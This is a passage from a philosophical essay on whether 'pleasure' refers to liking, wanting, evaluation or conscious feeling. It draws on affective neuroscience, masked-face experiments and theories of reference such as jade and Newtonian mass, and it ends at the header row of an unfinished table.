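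An experiment that separated pleasantness from choice value would settle the question. A dieter may find cake delicious and be unwilling to pay for it, while a patient may pay a great deal for bitter medicine. If the pattern shared across the senses followed how pleasant such things are, that would favour Carruthers. If it followed what people would give up to get them, that would favour Dolega. Existing studies provide partial evidence. *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* reports that orbitofrontal patterns during eating reflected how much people would pay for the food, but people usually pay more for food they enjoy. *Valence Encoding Signals in the Human Amygdala and the Willingness to Eat* deals with both liking and willingness to eat, and found that patterns in the amygdala followed 30 people's ratings of how much they liked foods. A decisive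 experiment would need to examine the orbitofrontal pattern and use more than one sense.

Brain damage could provide another test. If someone who lost the shared code could no longer choose between music and chocolate but still enjoyed both, pleasantness and value would be different things. If the same damage stopped both from being pleasant, Carruthers would be right that the shared code is pleasantness.

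Even if Dolega is right, valence would not be fragmented, because the word fits one of his two kinds better than the other. He uses "valence" for the character of experience, as did most of the researchers in Walle and Dukes's survey, and he gives the abstract scale a different name. But hedonists, who want to say how much greater one pleasure is than another, would have a new problem. If people compare a meal with a sunset on a scale that measures value for choice, their comparisons may not measure pleasure.

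Pleasure and suffering might also be separate quantities. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) says that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, so he treats them as two kinds of quantity that people can compare, rather than two ends of one line with a midpoint. A recent study of smells, *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, gives this some support. Its models could predict how pleasant an odour was from activity in several brain regions, but in two of them, the amygdala and the smell-processing piriform cortex, the predictions were better for unpleasant odours than for pleasant ones. This split isn't much of a problem for hedonists. They need a meaningful zero, and two separate quantities have one where there is no pleasure and no suffering. They also need the two quantities to be comparable, which Carruthers thinks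 they are.

### Pleasure as a representation of value

Carruthers also has a theory of what valence is, called evaluativism. On this theory, a pleasant experience represents its object as good, and an unpleasant one represents its object as bad. For example, the pleasure of eating a cookie represents the cookie as good, and the unpleasantness of a backache represents the state of the back as bad.

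"Good" here means adaptive, or roughly, good for survival and reproduction. Carruthers starts from how the brain appraises things. Natural selection has fixed the value of some things, such as food for a hungry animal or damage to its tissues, while the value of others is learned. For example, someone who eats a chicken salad and wakes up vomiting may find chicken disgusting for weeks. These appraisals produce valence, which then guides choices and further learning. If an apple tastes better than expected, the brain raises the value it stores for apples, and lowers it if the apple tastes worse. Valence can guide choices and learning only because it carries information about the overall balance of good and bad in a thing. On the theories of mental content that Carruthers accepts, a state represents certain information if it has its function because it carries that information, so valence represents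 this balance.

This doesn't require anyone to think "this is good". Carruthers compares valence to the impression that one flock of birds is larger than another, which people and many animals can have without counting or having the concept of a number. The distinction between valence and judgment matters because people often judge something to be bad without finding it unpleasant. A trainee doctor may find a gruesome wound hard to look at, while an experienced one doesn't mind the sight. Carruthers says both judge the wound to be bad, but only the trainee has the more primitive representation of badness.

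Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward defend a rival theory, reflexive imperativism. They hold that a pleasant experience has content like a command, "More of me!", and an unpleasant one has the content "Less of me!" Here "me" refers to the type of experience, so the pleasure of one bite of cookie is a command to have more experiences like it. This command is about the experience itself, whereas an evaluation is about the cookie. Someone can fail to carry out the command, but it can't be false, as an evaluation can.

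Barlassina's essay *Valence* gives a good argument for the command view. Someone eats a hot pepper and runs to the fridge for milk, knowing that the pepper has done no damage. If the unpleasantness only represented something bad happening in her mouth, knowing that this is false should stop her from acting on it. But she still wants the burning to stop. Barlassina concludes that the unpleasantness motivates her to stop the experience itself.

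An evaluativist can reply that primitive representations often persist even when we know better. A stick half in water looks bent to people who know that it is straight. This explains why the pepper still hurts, but it explains less well why she acts, since nobody tries to straighten the stick. Carruthers can give a better reply, because he allows the brain to appraise experiences as well as things in the world. The burning sensation can seem bad to her even when the state of her mouth does not worry her. He gives a similar account of a saint who feels proud when a crowd applauds her and is miserable about her pride. Her achievements seem good to her, but her pride seems bad. Barlassina objects that she should then feel some pleasure as well, and in his story she feels none. An evaluativist could answer that strong displeasure can drown out a weak pleasure. Still, the more often Carruthers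 has to say that the experience itself seems bad, the closer his theory comes to Barlassina's.

Carruthers's best argument against imperativism is the case of an accident by the road. People find the sight horrible and look anyway, often because it is so horrible. If its unpleasantness were the command "Less of me!", it should make them look away. Carruthers's own theory can explain why they look, since an animal needs to notice bad things as much as good ones. Imperativists could say that curiosity outweighs the command. Martínez and Barlassina, in *The informational profile of valence*, say something like this about a marathon runner whose exhaustion commands her to stop, but who has stronger reasons to keep running. This could explain why people keep looking at the accident, but it explains less well why the unpleasantness would draw their eyes there in the first place.

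Martínez and Barlassina also argue more generally that a state is more like a command if you can learn more from it about what the animal will do than about what the world is like. In a 1976 experiment on temperature, people found a cool stimulus pleasant when they were overheated and unpleasant when they were cold. So from knowing that someone felt pleasure, you can infer little about the temperature outside or inside her body, but a lot about whether she will move towards the source or away from it.

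Carruthers can say that the pleasure carries information about whether the stimulus is good for a body in that state. Martínez and Barlassina answer that this would be an oddly mixed property: cold outside and hot inside, or hot outside and cold inside. But it looks mixed only because of how they describe it. In both cases the stimulus brings the body back towards its normal temperature, which is a single property that matters for survival. I'd expect an animal's brain to keep track of it. So the experiment shows that valence is uninformative about temperature, but valence may still be informative about the world.

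The split between liking and wanting doesn't decide between the theories either. Rats with damage to the central amygdala make normal liking faces when they taste salt, but reject all except very weak salt solutions. Barlassina says that the taste still demands more of itself, but the damaged rats' decision system doesn't act on the demand. Carruthers says that appraisals can push an animal to act directly, without valence, so its actions need not match its liking. Both are possible, and both were easy to add after the fact.

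### Why would a representation be good?

A hedonist who adopts evaluativism can say that "pleasure" refers to these representations of value. This definition covers emotions and moods as well as tastes, gives hedonists a common scale, and, if Carruthers is right, picks out a natural kind that explains how animals learn and choose. The hedonist has to specify the primitive kind of evaluation, because someone can judge that a vaccination is good for her without enjoying it. With that restriction, the definition fits ordinary use fairly well, except that Carruthers thinks valence can be unconscious, and few people would call something a pleasure if nobody felt it.

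The difficulty is explaining why pleasure would be good, since a representation of something good doesn't have to be good itself. A photograph of a meal doesn't feed anyone, and a smoke alarm's ringing is useful because it warns people of fires, not valuable in itself. If the pleasure of eating soup represents the soup as good, it attributes the value to the soup. Hedonists instead say the soup is good only as a means to pleasure, which is good in itself. But if the pleasure represents the soup's goodness correctly, it's unclear why the value should be in the pleasure.

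A hedonist can answer that adaptive value is different from the value that ethics is about. On this view, the soup is good for survival, the pleasure represents this correctly, and only the pleasure is good in itself. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why pleasure is good in itself. A blood test can also accurately indicate what helps someone survive, and nobody thinks its result is good in itself.

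Mistaken pleasures make the problem harder. Sweetness is a sign of energy, so on a simple version of evaluativism, the pleasure of an artificially sweetened drink represents the drink as more nourishing than it is. The pain of a hot pepper represents damage that hasn't happened. Hedonists normally think such errors don't change how good or bad an experience is, so the pain of the pepper is just as bad as it would be if the damage were real, because it hurts just as much. But if a false evaluation has as much value as a true one, that value doesn't come from accuracy. It has to come from something else about the state, and the obvious candidate is how it feels.

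The hedonist could instead decide that accuracy counts, so that pleasure in something really good is worth more. Many people find that attractive when they think about someone who is happy because of a lie. But it changes hedonism, since pleasure would no longer be the only thing that matters. Two people could have experiences that feel exactly alike, and one would be better off because of a fact about the world. If adaptive value were the standard of accuracy, it would also have the strange result that enjoying a diet drink is worth less than enjoying a sugary one, because the diet drink has fewer calories.

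Evaluativism also weakens Sinhababu's argument from introspection and the older argument from motivation. If Carruthers is right, someone who introspects while enjoying soup notices that the soup seems good, and she may mistake this for noticing that her experience is good. Sinhababu could reply that she notices both, but then he needs to explain how she can tell them apart by introspection. Carruthers doubts that we can even tell by introspection whether evaluativism or its rival is true.

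The argument from motivation works only if pleasure is the only thing people want for its own sake. Carruthers's view implies that they usually want things in the world, which seem good when they imagine them. He gives the example of people who die for a revolution because the world they imagine after it seems better than one in which they live on and nothing changes. They don't imagine any pleasure of their own. Barlassina replies that such people often identify with their group so strongly that they can imagine enjoying the victory through it. He cites studies in which this sense of oneness preceded extreme self-sacrifice among fighters and religious fundamentalists. That may be true of many of them, but a parent who takes out life insurance can want her children to be comfortable without imagining herself there to enjoy it.

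Reflexive imperativism seems to fit hedonism better, since it makes pleasure about itself. It also avoids the problem of mistaken pleasures, because it treats pleasures as commands, which can't be false. Carruthers warns that if all decisions depend on valence, imperativism would make people motivational hedonists, who do everything to get certain experiences for themselves. But Barlassina denies that all decisions depend on valence. He thinks most motivation has nothing to do with pleasant or unpleasant feelings, such as the motivation to move his hands over the keyboard.

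A demand for more of something doesn't make it worth having, either. Chain letters include a request to copy them, but the copies don't make the world better. If pleasure is worth having, something other than the demand must make it so. Barlassina admits to being puzzled about why animals have such experiences at all, when evolution could have given them urges without any feeling. An animal with only those urges might behave much as we do. A hedonist who thinks its life would contain nothing good can't be valuing pleasure for the commands.

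## Reactions to faces nobody reports seeing: pleasure as conscious feeling

Such a hedonist probably values pleasure for how it feels. If "pleasure" refers to conscious pleasantness, it matters whether the other components of valence can occur without being felt. Unlike rats, people can report what they feel. Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, argued that a person can have a liking reaction, be completely unaware of it, and still have it affect what she does.

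### The thirsty students

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, tested this idea on 39 students. The students rated their thirst, then sorted faces on a screen into male and female. Each of these faces had a neutral expression and stayed up for 400 milliseconds, just after another face flashed for 16 milliseconds. In the first eight trials, the flashed faces were also neutral. In the next eight, they were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the student.

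The students then poured and drank as much as they liked from a pitcher of sweet lemon-lime drink, while the researchers secretly weighed the amounts. The students also rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt, some before the drink and some after.

Thirsty students poured and drank much more after happy faces than after angry ones. For a student one standard deviation thirstier than average, the researchers estimated 79 millilitres poured and 46 drunk after happy faces, compared with 37 and 12 after angry ones. The faces had no reliable effect on how much students who weren't thirsty poured or drank, or on anyone's mood. Thirsty students felt slightly worse after the happy faces, but that difference could easily be chance.

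In a second study, 29 students took a single sip of the drink and rated it. Thirsty students who tasted and rated it right after the faces would pay 38 cents for a can if the faces were happy and 10 cents if they were angry. Thirsty students also wanted to drink about another half cup after happy faces, but only another sip or two after angry ones. A questionnaire of 20 mood words, such as "excited" and "irritable", again showed no change.

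These are large effects from small samples, and there are other reasons for caution. Both studies included a later round in which the flashed faces had the opposite expression, and that round produced no significant effects. The researchers suggest that reactions to faces wear off with repetition. They may be right, but an effect that appears in only one of two rounds is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears in both. The effect on price also vanished among students who filled in the mood questionnaire first. If the reaction fades that fast, a brief feeling might also fade before students finish the questionnaire, which could then miss it. This explanation fits the first study less well, because it asked only two quick questions about feelings.

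The same laboratory repeated the experiment in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* (Winkielman and Gogolushko, 2018). The researchers showed both happy and angry faces to each of 50 students, for 10 milliseconds in one group and for a visible 200 milliseconds in the other. Thirsty students again drank more after happy faces, whether or not the faces were visible, and reported no change in mood. In a second experiment, 24 students saw pictures of things such as dogs and guns, and another 24 saw words for such things. The students who saw pictures drank more after pleasant ones, but this time thirst made no difference. Winkielman and Gogolushko call their conclusion about feelings very tentative, because it would take much larger samples to show that the faces had no effect on mood.

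### Unfelt or unreported?

Winkielman and colleagues had checked whether students could see the flashed faces by showing them two faces after a flash and asking which one had just appeared. Students in the first study were right 51.6% of the time, about chance. In *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* (2012), Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues object that the two faces always had the same expression and differed only in sex or ethnicity. A student who couldn't tell which man had appeared might still have noticed that he was angry. In an earlier experiment by Murphy and Zajonc, people could tell the expressions apart well above chance, although the faces were probably at least as hard to see.

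So the students may have faintly seen the expressions. This doesn't show that they felt anything in response, but a feeling could also have been too faint for them to report. Shevrin and colleagues distinguish having an experience from noticing that you have it. At a noisy party, you may hear a remark and realise only a moment later that you heard it. Similarly, a student might feel slightly better for a second but report her usual mood when asked.

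Howard Shevrin thought that affect could be unconscious, but the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp thought that it is always conscious, since it guides behaviour by making things feel good or bad. In this paper's two experiments, they and their colleagues flashed pleasant and unpleasant words so briefly that people couldn't tell whether anything had appeared. People reported feeling more powerful when the words switched from unpleasant to pleasant, and less powerful after the opposite switch, but their ratings of how pleasant they felt didn't change. This didn't settle the dispute, because an unfelt pleasant reaction might have made people feel stronger, or the meanings of the words alone might have done so.

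People's reports of how they feel can sometimes reflect a response to something unseen. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* describes an experiment by Öhman and Soares in which people reported feeling worse after seeing snakes or spiders too briefly to identify them than after seeing flowers or mushrooms. But Winkielman and colleagues note that a smile is a mild stimulus compared with a snake, especially for people with a phobia, such as those in that experiment. A mood scale that detects a phobic person's fear may still miss the effect of a smile.

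In *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, Zhang and Winkielman (2026) suggest another explanation, that the faces may have changed how good the drink seemed without producing a separate mood. Parents, for example, often experience their baby as charming without noticing the charm as a feeling of their own. If the drink seemed better in this way, the students' reaction was conscious, but a question about mood would miss it because it was part of how they experienced the drink. However, the faces didn't change how delicious the students said the drink was, so if it seemed better, it probably seemed more tempting rather than tastier.

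Drinking more, asking for more and offering to pay more are all signs of wanting. The deliciousness ratings, which come closest to measuring liking, stayed the same. Berridge and Winkielman propose that the unconscious liking is a reaction to the smile, and that this reaction then makes the drink more attractive, but nobody observed it directly. In the rat experiments, researchers could film the animals' faces. The masked-face experiments are therefore better evidence for unfelt wanting than for unfelt liking.

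Brain stimulation provides clearer evidence that bodily reactions can occur without the usual feeling. Zhang and Winkielman describe a study in which electrical stimulation of the amygdala produced changes such as faster heartbeat and breathing in eight people, only one of whom reported fear. But these reactions are typical of fear, and a similar study of pleasure would be more relevant here. Unfelt liking is a reasonable hypothesis, and it would be surprising if all the brain's hedonic processing were conscious, but nobody has yet shown that unfelt liking occurs in people.

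### How the brain might build a feeling

If liking can occur unfelt, then feeling pleasure requires something more to happen in the brain. According to constructionist theories, the brain builds feelings from simpler ingredients, including signals from the body and learned concepts. The theories differ on which feelings the brain builds this way.

In *Solving the Emotion Paradox*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people experience an emotion such as anger, sadness or fear when they categorise a more basic state, core affect, using what they have learned about emotions. Core affect is already pleasant or unpleasant before they categorise it. A woman with a pounding heart and an unpleasant feeling might experience fear before an exam and anger during an argument. Barrett compares this to seeing colours, which also involves sorting sensory input into categories.

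Part of Barrett's evidence is that different measures of emotion agree poorly about which emotion someone has. In studies that found some agreement between facial behaviour and reported anger or sadness, the effect sizes ranged from 0.34 to 0.52. Facial behaviour, bodily responses and reports agreed much better on how positive or negative a feeling was, and how intense, with effect sizes from 0.76 to 0.90. So Barrett's theory treats anger as something constructed, and valence as part of what it is constructed from. A hedonist can accept this, because hedonism requires pleasantness to be real but doesn't require pride and relief to be separate natural kinds.

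LeDoux and others make a claim that matters more to hedonism, that conscious feeling itself depends on further processing in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Without that processing, an animal may detect a threat and freeze, but LeDoux calls this a defence reaction and doesn't assume that the animal feels afraid. Zhang and Winkielman report that drugs that reduce people's fear often leave such reactions intact, while drugs that suppress the reactions have little effect on the fear. Panksepp held instead that feelings arise deep in the brainstem and don't require the cortex.

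If LeDoux's account also applies to pleasure, activity in the hedonic hotspots isn't pleasant without further processing in the cortex. His evidence is mostly about fear, so applying the account to pleasure is a conjecture, and neuroscientists still disagree about where feelings arise. The disagreement matters a lot to a hedonist who cares only about feelings. Rats enjoy sugar and newborn babies enjoy milk if Panksepp is right, but we don't know whether they do if LeDoux is.

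Neither account makes pleasantness an illusion. In the same way, people still remember things even though, as Barrett points out, psychologists now think the brain puts a memory together a little differently each time instead of storing and retrieving it like a file.

### Two arguments from introspection

Conscious feeling fits the ordinary use of "pleasure" better than any other single component. People enjoying a hot bath feel good, while addicts in joyless craving don't. It is less clear how much conscious feeling explains. Zhang and Winkielman describe an experiment in which people frowned faster when a picture showed an angry posture than when it showed a happy one. This difference lasted through three rounds, although the happy postures gave people less pleasure by the last round, so the feeling apparently didn't drive the frowning. But something can be good without causing much, so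 this is a bigger problem for a psychologist looking for explanations than for a hedonist.

The best case for choosing feeling comes from arguments that we learn by introspection that pleasure is good. Sinhababu's version, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, has three premises. The first defines the reliability of a process as the probability that the beliefs it produces are true. The second is that introspection reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good. The third is that no other process is a reliable source of moral beliefs, except by building on moral beliefs that are already true. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

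He supports the second premise by comparing pleasure with sound. When you attend to hearing a noise, you learn that your experience has a certain volume, and when you attend to a pleasure, you learn that it is good. Introspection is reliable about the volume, so he infers that it is also reliable about the goodness. Galileo reasoned similarly that he could trust his telescope about Jupiter's moons because it was accurate about distant things on Earth.

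It doesn't follow immediately that only felt pleasure is good. A woman who can find truffles only by their smell can't conclude that there are no odourless truffles. But if nobody has any other way of finding truffles, she has no reason to believe in odourless ones. Sinhababu's third premise is the similar claim that no process other than introspection could reveal that an unfelt reaction is good. Introspection can't reveal this either, because it produces beliefs only about experience. If he's right, we have no reason to believe that unfelt liking has value, but his argument doesn't show that it has none.

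Sinhababu infers from his own pleasure that other people's pleasure is good, although he can't introspect theirs. His comparison with sound suggests a reason not to infer the same about unfelt liking, even if it occurs in the same part of the brain. The volume he describes belongs to the experience of hearing. If a tree falls and nobody hears it, the air vibrates, but there is no experience that could be loud or quiet. If the goodness of pleasure is likewise part of how it feels, unfelt liking doesn't have it.

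In his second argument, Sinhababu holds that pleasant feelings such as hope represent things as good, and that they are accurate if they match their objects, as a replica is accurate if it matches the original. He concludes that everyone should hope for pleasure, because other pleasure is the only thing that everyone's pleasure could match. It's hard to see why hope should work like a replica, since a hope for peace doesn't seem to need to resemble peace. But if it does work that way, an unfelt reaction is a poor match for a pleasant feeling.

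Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, ties value to feeling even more closely. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing every quality of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". According to Rawlette, these qualities give us our concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness. Creatures without them might pursue and avoid things, but would have no concept of something being worth pursuing for its own sake. On her view, being intrinsically good just means having this felt quality, so unfelt liking has no intrinsic value by definition, however much it resembles pleasure in other ways.

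She also argues that the badness of pain is more than a tendency to avoid something. People sometimes pull away by reflex without feeling pain, and newborn babies seem to feel pain without being able to plan how to avoid it. She cites the surgeon Paul Brand, who built gloves and socks with pressure sensors for patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet to leprosy. The sensors warned them when they were injuring themselves, but the patients carried on. A colleague of Brand's concluded that the signal had to hurt. When the team made it hurt, the patients switched it off. The story suggests that a painful signal motivates people differently from a neutral warning, but it doesn't show whether the motivation comes from the painful feeling or from the unfelt processes that normally accompany it.

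### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith (2022), in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, is willing to grant that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that people know this feel directly, but he denies that this tells them pleasure is good. To call pleasure good, in the ethical sense, is to say that there is reason to promote it, which goes beyond describing how it feels. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can enjoy a bath as much as anyone and fully agree about how it feels, so introspection doesn't reveal any fact about the bath that the nihilist has missed.

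Hedonists can answer that goodness is the same thing as pleasantness, so anyone who notices one has noticed the other. Carlsmith replies that the argument then depends entirely on this identity, which nobody finds by introspecting. Rawlette needs a theory of what "good" means, and she has to defend it with ordinary philosophical arguments. Sinhababu argues that it's simplest to identify goodness with pleasure, because pleasure is the only form of goodness that a reliable process has discovered, just as H2O is the only form of water anyone has found. But this assumes that we have already discovered by introspection that pleasure is good, which Carlsmith disputes.

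Carlsmith illustrates the problem with Wendell, who enjoys a hot bath and thinks his pleasure is good. Wendell also sees a neighbour drug a physicist and put her in a machine that gives her pleasant illusions for the rest of her life, which she had clearly refused in advance. He is convinced that this is wrong, even if it makes her happier. A hedonist wants Wendell to keep his belief about the bath and give up his belief about the physicist. But telling him that he is directly aware of the bath's pleasantness gives him no reason to do so unless he already accepts that pleasantness and goodness are the same.

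I think this criticism succeeds against the claim that introspection shows pleasure to be the only good, but it is a much weaker objection to choosing feeling over unfelt liking. Carlsmith agrees that people have unusually strong convictions about the value of pleasure and that they form them by attending to how it feels. Almost everyone has such a conviction about felt pain, and hardly anyone has one about unfelt reactions. A hedonist can rely on this difference without claiming special access to value, but if she relies on ordinary convictions, she also has to take Wendell's seriously.

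### Concepts, cultures and the number of feelings

If the brain uses concepts to build feelings, people with different concepts may feel different things. Rawlette answers the simplest version of this worry well. If one person enjoys chilli and another finds it painful, that shows only that the same food causes different experiences. The pleasure is good wherever it occurs, so a cook should serve them different dishes.

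The worry is more serious if pleasantness itself varies. Suppose people in two cultures both call their experiences pleasant, but their brains build the pleasantness from different concepts. A hedonist can compare their pleasures only if the two feelings have something in common, which using the same word doesn't guarantee. On Barrett's account this problem mostly doesn't arise, because concepts shape the emotion, while core affect is already pleasant or unpleasant. It would arise if pleasantness also depended on learned concepts, and then a baby smiling at its mother might not yet have learned to feel pleasure.

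Introspection also may not reveal how many felt qualities there are. Sinhababu says that all pleasures make a person feel better, holding everything else fixed. But two different qualities could each do this, just as salt and lemon juice can each make a soup taste better. The philosopher Ivar Labukt has suggested that there are several hedonic tones.

Rawlette offers two kinds of evidence for a single quality. Opioid drugs reduce both the badness of physical pain and signs of distress in animals separated from their companions. In research by Michel Cabanac and others, people rated physical and mental pleasures on a common scale, and their later choices tended to produce the highest total. Both findings are compatible with several qualities, as is the evidence about paracetamol and choice that Barlassina summarises.

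Carlsmith lists other reasons for doubting introspection. Someone who expects a burn may briefly mistake a cold touch for a hot one. Most people think they see sharply across their whole field of vision, but they see only the centre clearly. If people can be wrong about something as familiar as their own eyesight, they could easily fail to notice that pleasantness is two feelings. Pleasure could still be valuable, since both feelings might be good. But a hedonist would have to decide how much of one was worth a given amount of the other, and introspection would be little help to someone who couldn't use it to tell them apart.

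### What unfelt liking would be worth

Suppose a device kept someone's liking system highly active through a night of dreamless sleep. She feels nothing and wakes up in her usual mood. On Rawlette's view, the night has no more intrinsic value for her than any other. Sinhababu's argument gives no reason to think it has more. Panksepp would deny that such a night is possible, because he thinks that a reaction this strong would be conscious and that she would have a wonderful night.

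A hedonist who takes "pleasure" to mean liking, felt or unfelt, has to say the night was very good for her. On this view, it might even have been better than an evening she enjoyed with friends, if her liking system was less active that evening. Carruthers thinks valence can be unconscious, so his theory leads to a similar result for a hedonist who values valence as such. I doubt many people would give up the evening for the night.

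Unfelt suffering raises the same issue. If a patient's brain reacts to surgery as bad while a general anaesthetic keeps her unconscious, a hedonist who counts unfelt reactions has to regard the operation as terrible for her. A hedonist who counts only feelings can say that the anaesthetic prevented her suffering, but has to be sure that it did. If the drug only stopped the patient from reporting and remembering her pain, the operation was as bad while it lasted as it would have been without the drug.

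## Jade and Newtonian mass: one word for two properties

The arguments from introspection favour conscious feeling over unfelt liking as what is good, but they don't show what people mean by "pleasure". Someone who enjoyed a peach two hundred years ago had both a liking reaction and a pleasant feeling, and no reason to ask which of them she was calling a pleasure. Perhaps nothing she said or thought referred to one rather than the other. Philosophers of science have studied two other words that may have been in this position, "jade" and Newton's "mass".

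### How jadeite became jade

People now use "jade" for two minerals. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, but they have the same distinctive texture. Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, discusses jade as an unusual case for the causal account of reference, on which "water" normally covers whatever shares the hidden structure of the local samples. In his thought experiment, the lakes of a distant planet, Twin Earth, contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Putnam says this liquid isn't water, because our samples were all H2O. But he thinks that if both liquids had been plentiful on Earth, it would have been correct to say there were two kinds of water, just as there are two kinds of jade.

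Putnam adds that if the samples had a great many different structures, the word would apply to anything with the right surface features, whatever its structure. Some disease names turned out to work this way, because the patients, unlike those with tuberculosis, share a set of symptoms but no common cause.

Joseph LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, tells the history of jade differently. For thousands of years, Chinese craftsmen worked with nephrite alone. They knew it so well that when they came across jadeite, they immediately recognised it as a different mineral. After some debate, they decided to call it jade too. They were in the position of a traveller to Twin Earth, and according to Putnam's theory their choice was a mistake.

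LaPorte concludes that earlier use of the word had not settled whether jadeite was jade. Speakers could have decided either way, and their decision made the meaning more precise. Jewellers have decided similar cases in opposite ways. They extended "topaz", once the name of a yellow stone, to blue stones with basically the same structure, but they didn't extend "ruby" to stones that differ from rubies only in colour. LaPorte even denies that biologists discovered that whales aren't fish. He thinks they made the vague word "fish" more exact. The facts still ruled out some decisions, such as classifying whales as rodents.

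Neil Levy, in a review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, doubts that jade refutes Putnam. The Chinese sometimes distinguish the two minerals, so calling both of them jade may be no more significant than calling koalas bears. Françoise Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind …?*, also rejects LaPorte's analysis. She points out that "jade" behaved in every way like the name of a natural kind until the 1860s, and argues that philosophers need to distinguish scientific natural kinds from common ones. Whether or not the history of jade refutes Putnam, it shows that speakers can use a word successfully for a very long time before anything forces them to decide how far it extends.

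The same may be true of "pleasure". Before affective science, hardly anyone needed to decide whether an unfelt liking reaction counts as pleasure. If LaPorte is right, there may be no fact about whether the word already covers such reactions, and people will have to decide whether it should.

But hedonists can't settle their doctrine by such a decision. What the craftsmen called jadeite affected little except how people talked and perhaps what they paid. If English speakers agreed to call unfelt liking reactions pleasures, a night of dreamless sleep with a highly active liking system would become a night of pleasure, but the agreement wouldn't make it any better for the sleeper.

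Jade is also an imperfect model for pleasure because an ordinary piece of jade is one mineral or the other, whereas liking and feeling are both present when someone enjoys a peach. Newton's "mass" is a closer match because every object he weighed had both properties that his word might have referred to.

### Newton's two masses

In Newton's physics, a body has a single mass. The theory of relativity allows physicists to define two quantities that each resemble it. Rest mass, also called proper mass, is the same however fast the body is moving. Relativistic mass increases with speed. If *m*₀ is the rest mass, *v* the speed and *c* the speed of light, the relativistic mass is

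*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

A body with a rest mass of one kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. At the speed of an airliner, the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newton could not have measured the difference.

His beliefs about mass don't settle which one he meant, either. He thought that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about which property Newtonians were referring to. He held that their word "mass" partially referred to both, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains.

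Field calls this partial denotation. A word partially denotes several things if each is an acceptable candidate for its referent and nothing makes any one of them the referent. To evaluate a sentence containing the word, you check whether the sentence is true under each candidate. It is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. Smith and Brogaard describe the same rule for names of things with vague boundaries, and call sentences "supertrue" if they are true under every candidate and "superfalse" if they are false under every candidate.

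"A resting cannonball has more mass than a resting musket ball" is true on both assignments, so it would be true if Newton said it. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass does not depend on speed" are each true on one assignment and false on the other, so each is neither true nor false. Joining them with "and" produces a false sentence, because each assignment makes one of them false. Newton's theory can therefore be false as a whole even though many of the things he said using the word "mass" were true. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* (2014) explains that philosophers developed theories of partial reference partly to show that discarded theories such as Newton's were approximately true.

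Some philosophers think Newton's word "mass" always had one referent. *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment* (2015) points out that most physicists today reject the notion of relativistic mass, and takes Newton to have been referring to rest mass. On this view, Newton was wrong to think that the mass of a whole is always the sum of the masses of its parts. For example, a sealed box of hot gas has more rest mass than the box and the molecules have separately, because the molecules' energy of motion adds to the total. But relativistic mass does add up as Newton expected. The preferences of later physicists are also weak evidence of what Newton meant, since they may prefer rest mass just because it is more convenient.

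### When nothing fits perfectly

Field's treatment requires the candidates to be about equally good. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, offers a way to judge this for words about the mind. He thinks everyone has a rough, mostly unspoken theory of how people work, which he calls folk psychology. This theory associates each mental state with a causal role, meaning what typically causes the state and what it typically causes. A word such as "pain" then refers to whatever state typically fills the role of pain.

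A state can fill its role imperfectly and still deserve the name. For example, *From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026) argues that mass is no longer a basic notion in modern field theory, but that rest energy divided by *c*² counts as mass because it plays a similar role. Lewis says that if nothing comes close to filling the role, the name refers to nothing. No sharp line separates these outcomes. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, called one gas "dephlogisticated air". Lewis thinks it is indeterminate whether they were referring to oxygen or to nothing.

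Lewis used to say that if two states fill the role equally well, the name has no referent. He later preferred Field's approach, on which the name is ambiguous between them. He compares such a name to the phrase "the moon of Mars". Mars has two moons, and he would rather say that the phrase refers ambiguously than that it refers to neither.

Pleasure might be roughly the state that sweets, warm baths and good company cause, that makes people smile and want the experience to continue, and that they can usually tell they have. Wanting fits this role badly, because it often comes before the bath or the sweet, and people with compulsions can have it without enjoying what they get. Liking fits better, since it occurs when the reward arrives and produces the facial expressions. Conscious feeling is the only one of the three that people must notice, but it may cause less of their behaviour than they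 think. Evaluation is harder to judge, because on Carruthers's theory it is an account of what liking and feeling are, not a rival to them.

If there is a tie, it is probably between liking and conscious feeling, though even that tie isn't certain. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that it is normally unclear which assumptions belong to a term's definition, but that this doesn't normally make its reference indeterminate. Two people can disagree about whether the definition of pleasure includes the claim that people can usually tell when they have it, and this won't matter as long as the same state satisfies both definitions. It matters if unfelt liking occurs, because only the definition without that claim would include it.

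### Four states of mind

The table applies these ideas to four simplified cases and shows whether it is true to call each one pleasure. In the first, someone is hungry and enjoying her soup. In the second, a gambler has a strong urge to play a machine that he doesn't enjoy and considers a waste of money. In the third, someone sits contentedly in the garden after dinner, with no urge to do or get anything. The fourth is a liking reaction that nobody feels, assuming such reactions occur.

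| State | Components present | Disjunctive reading | Conjunctive reading | Partial denotation, all four candidates | Partial denotation, liking and feeling only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
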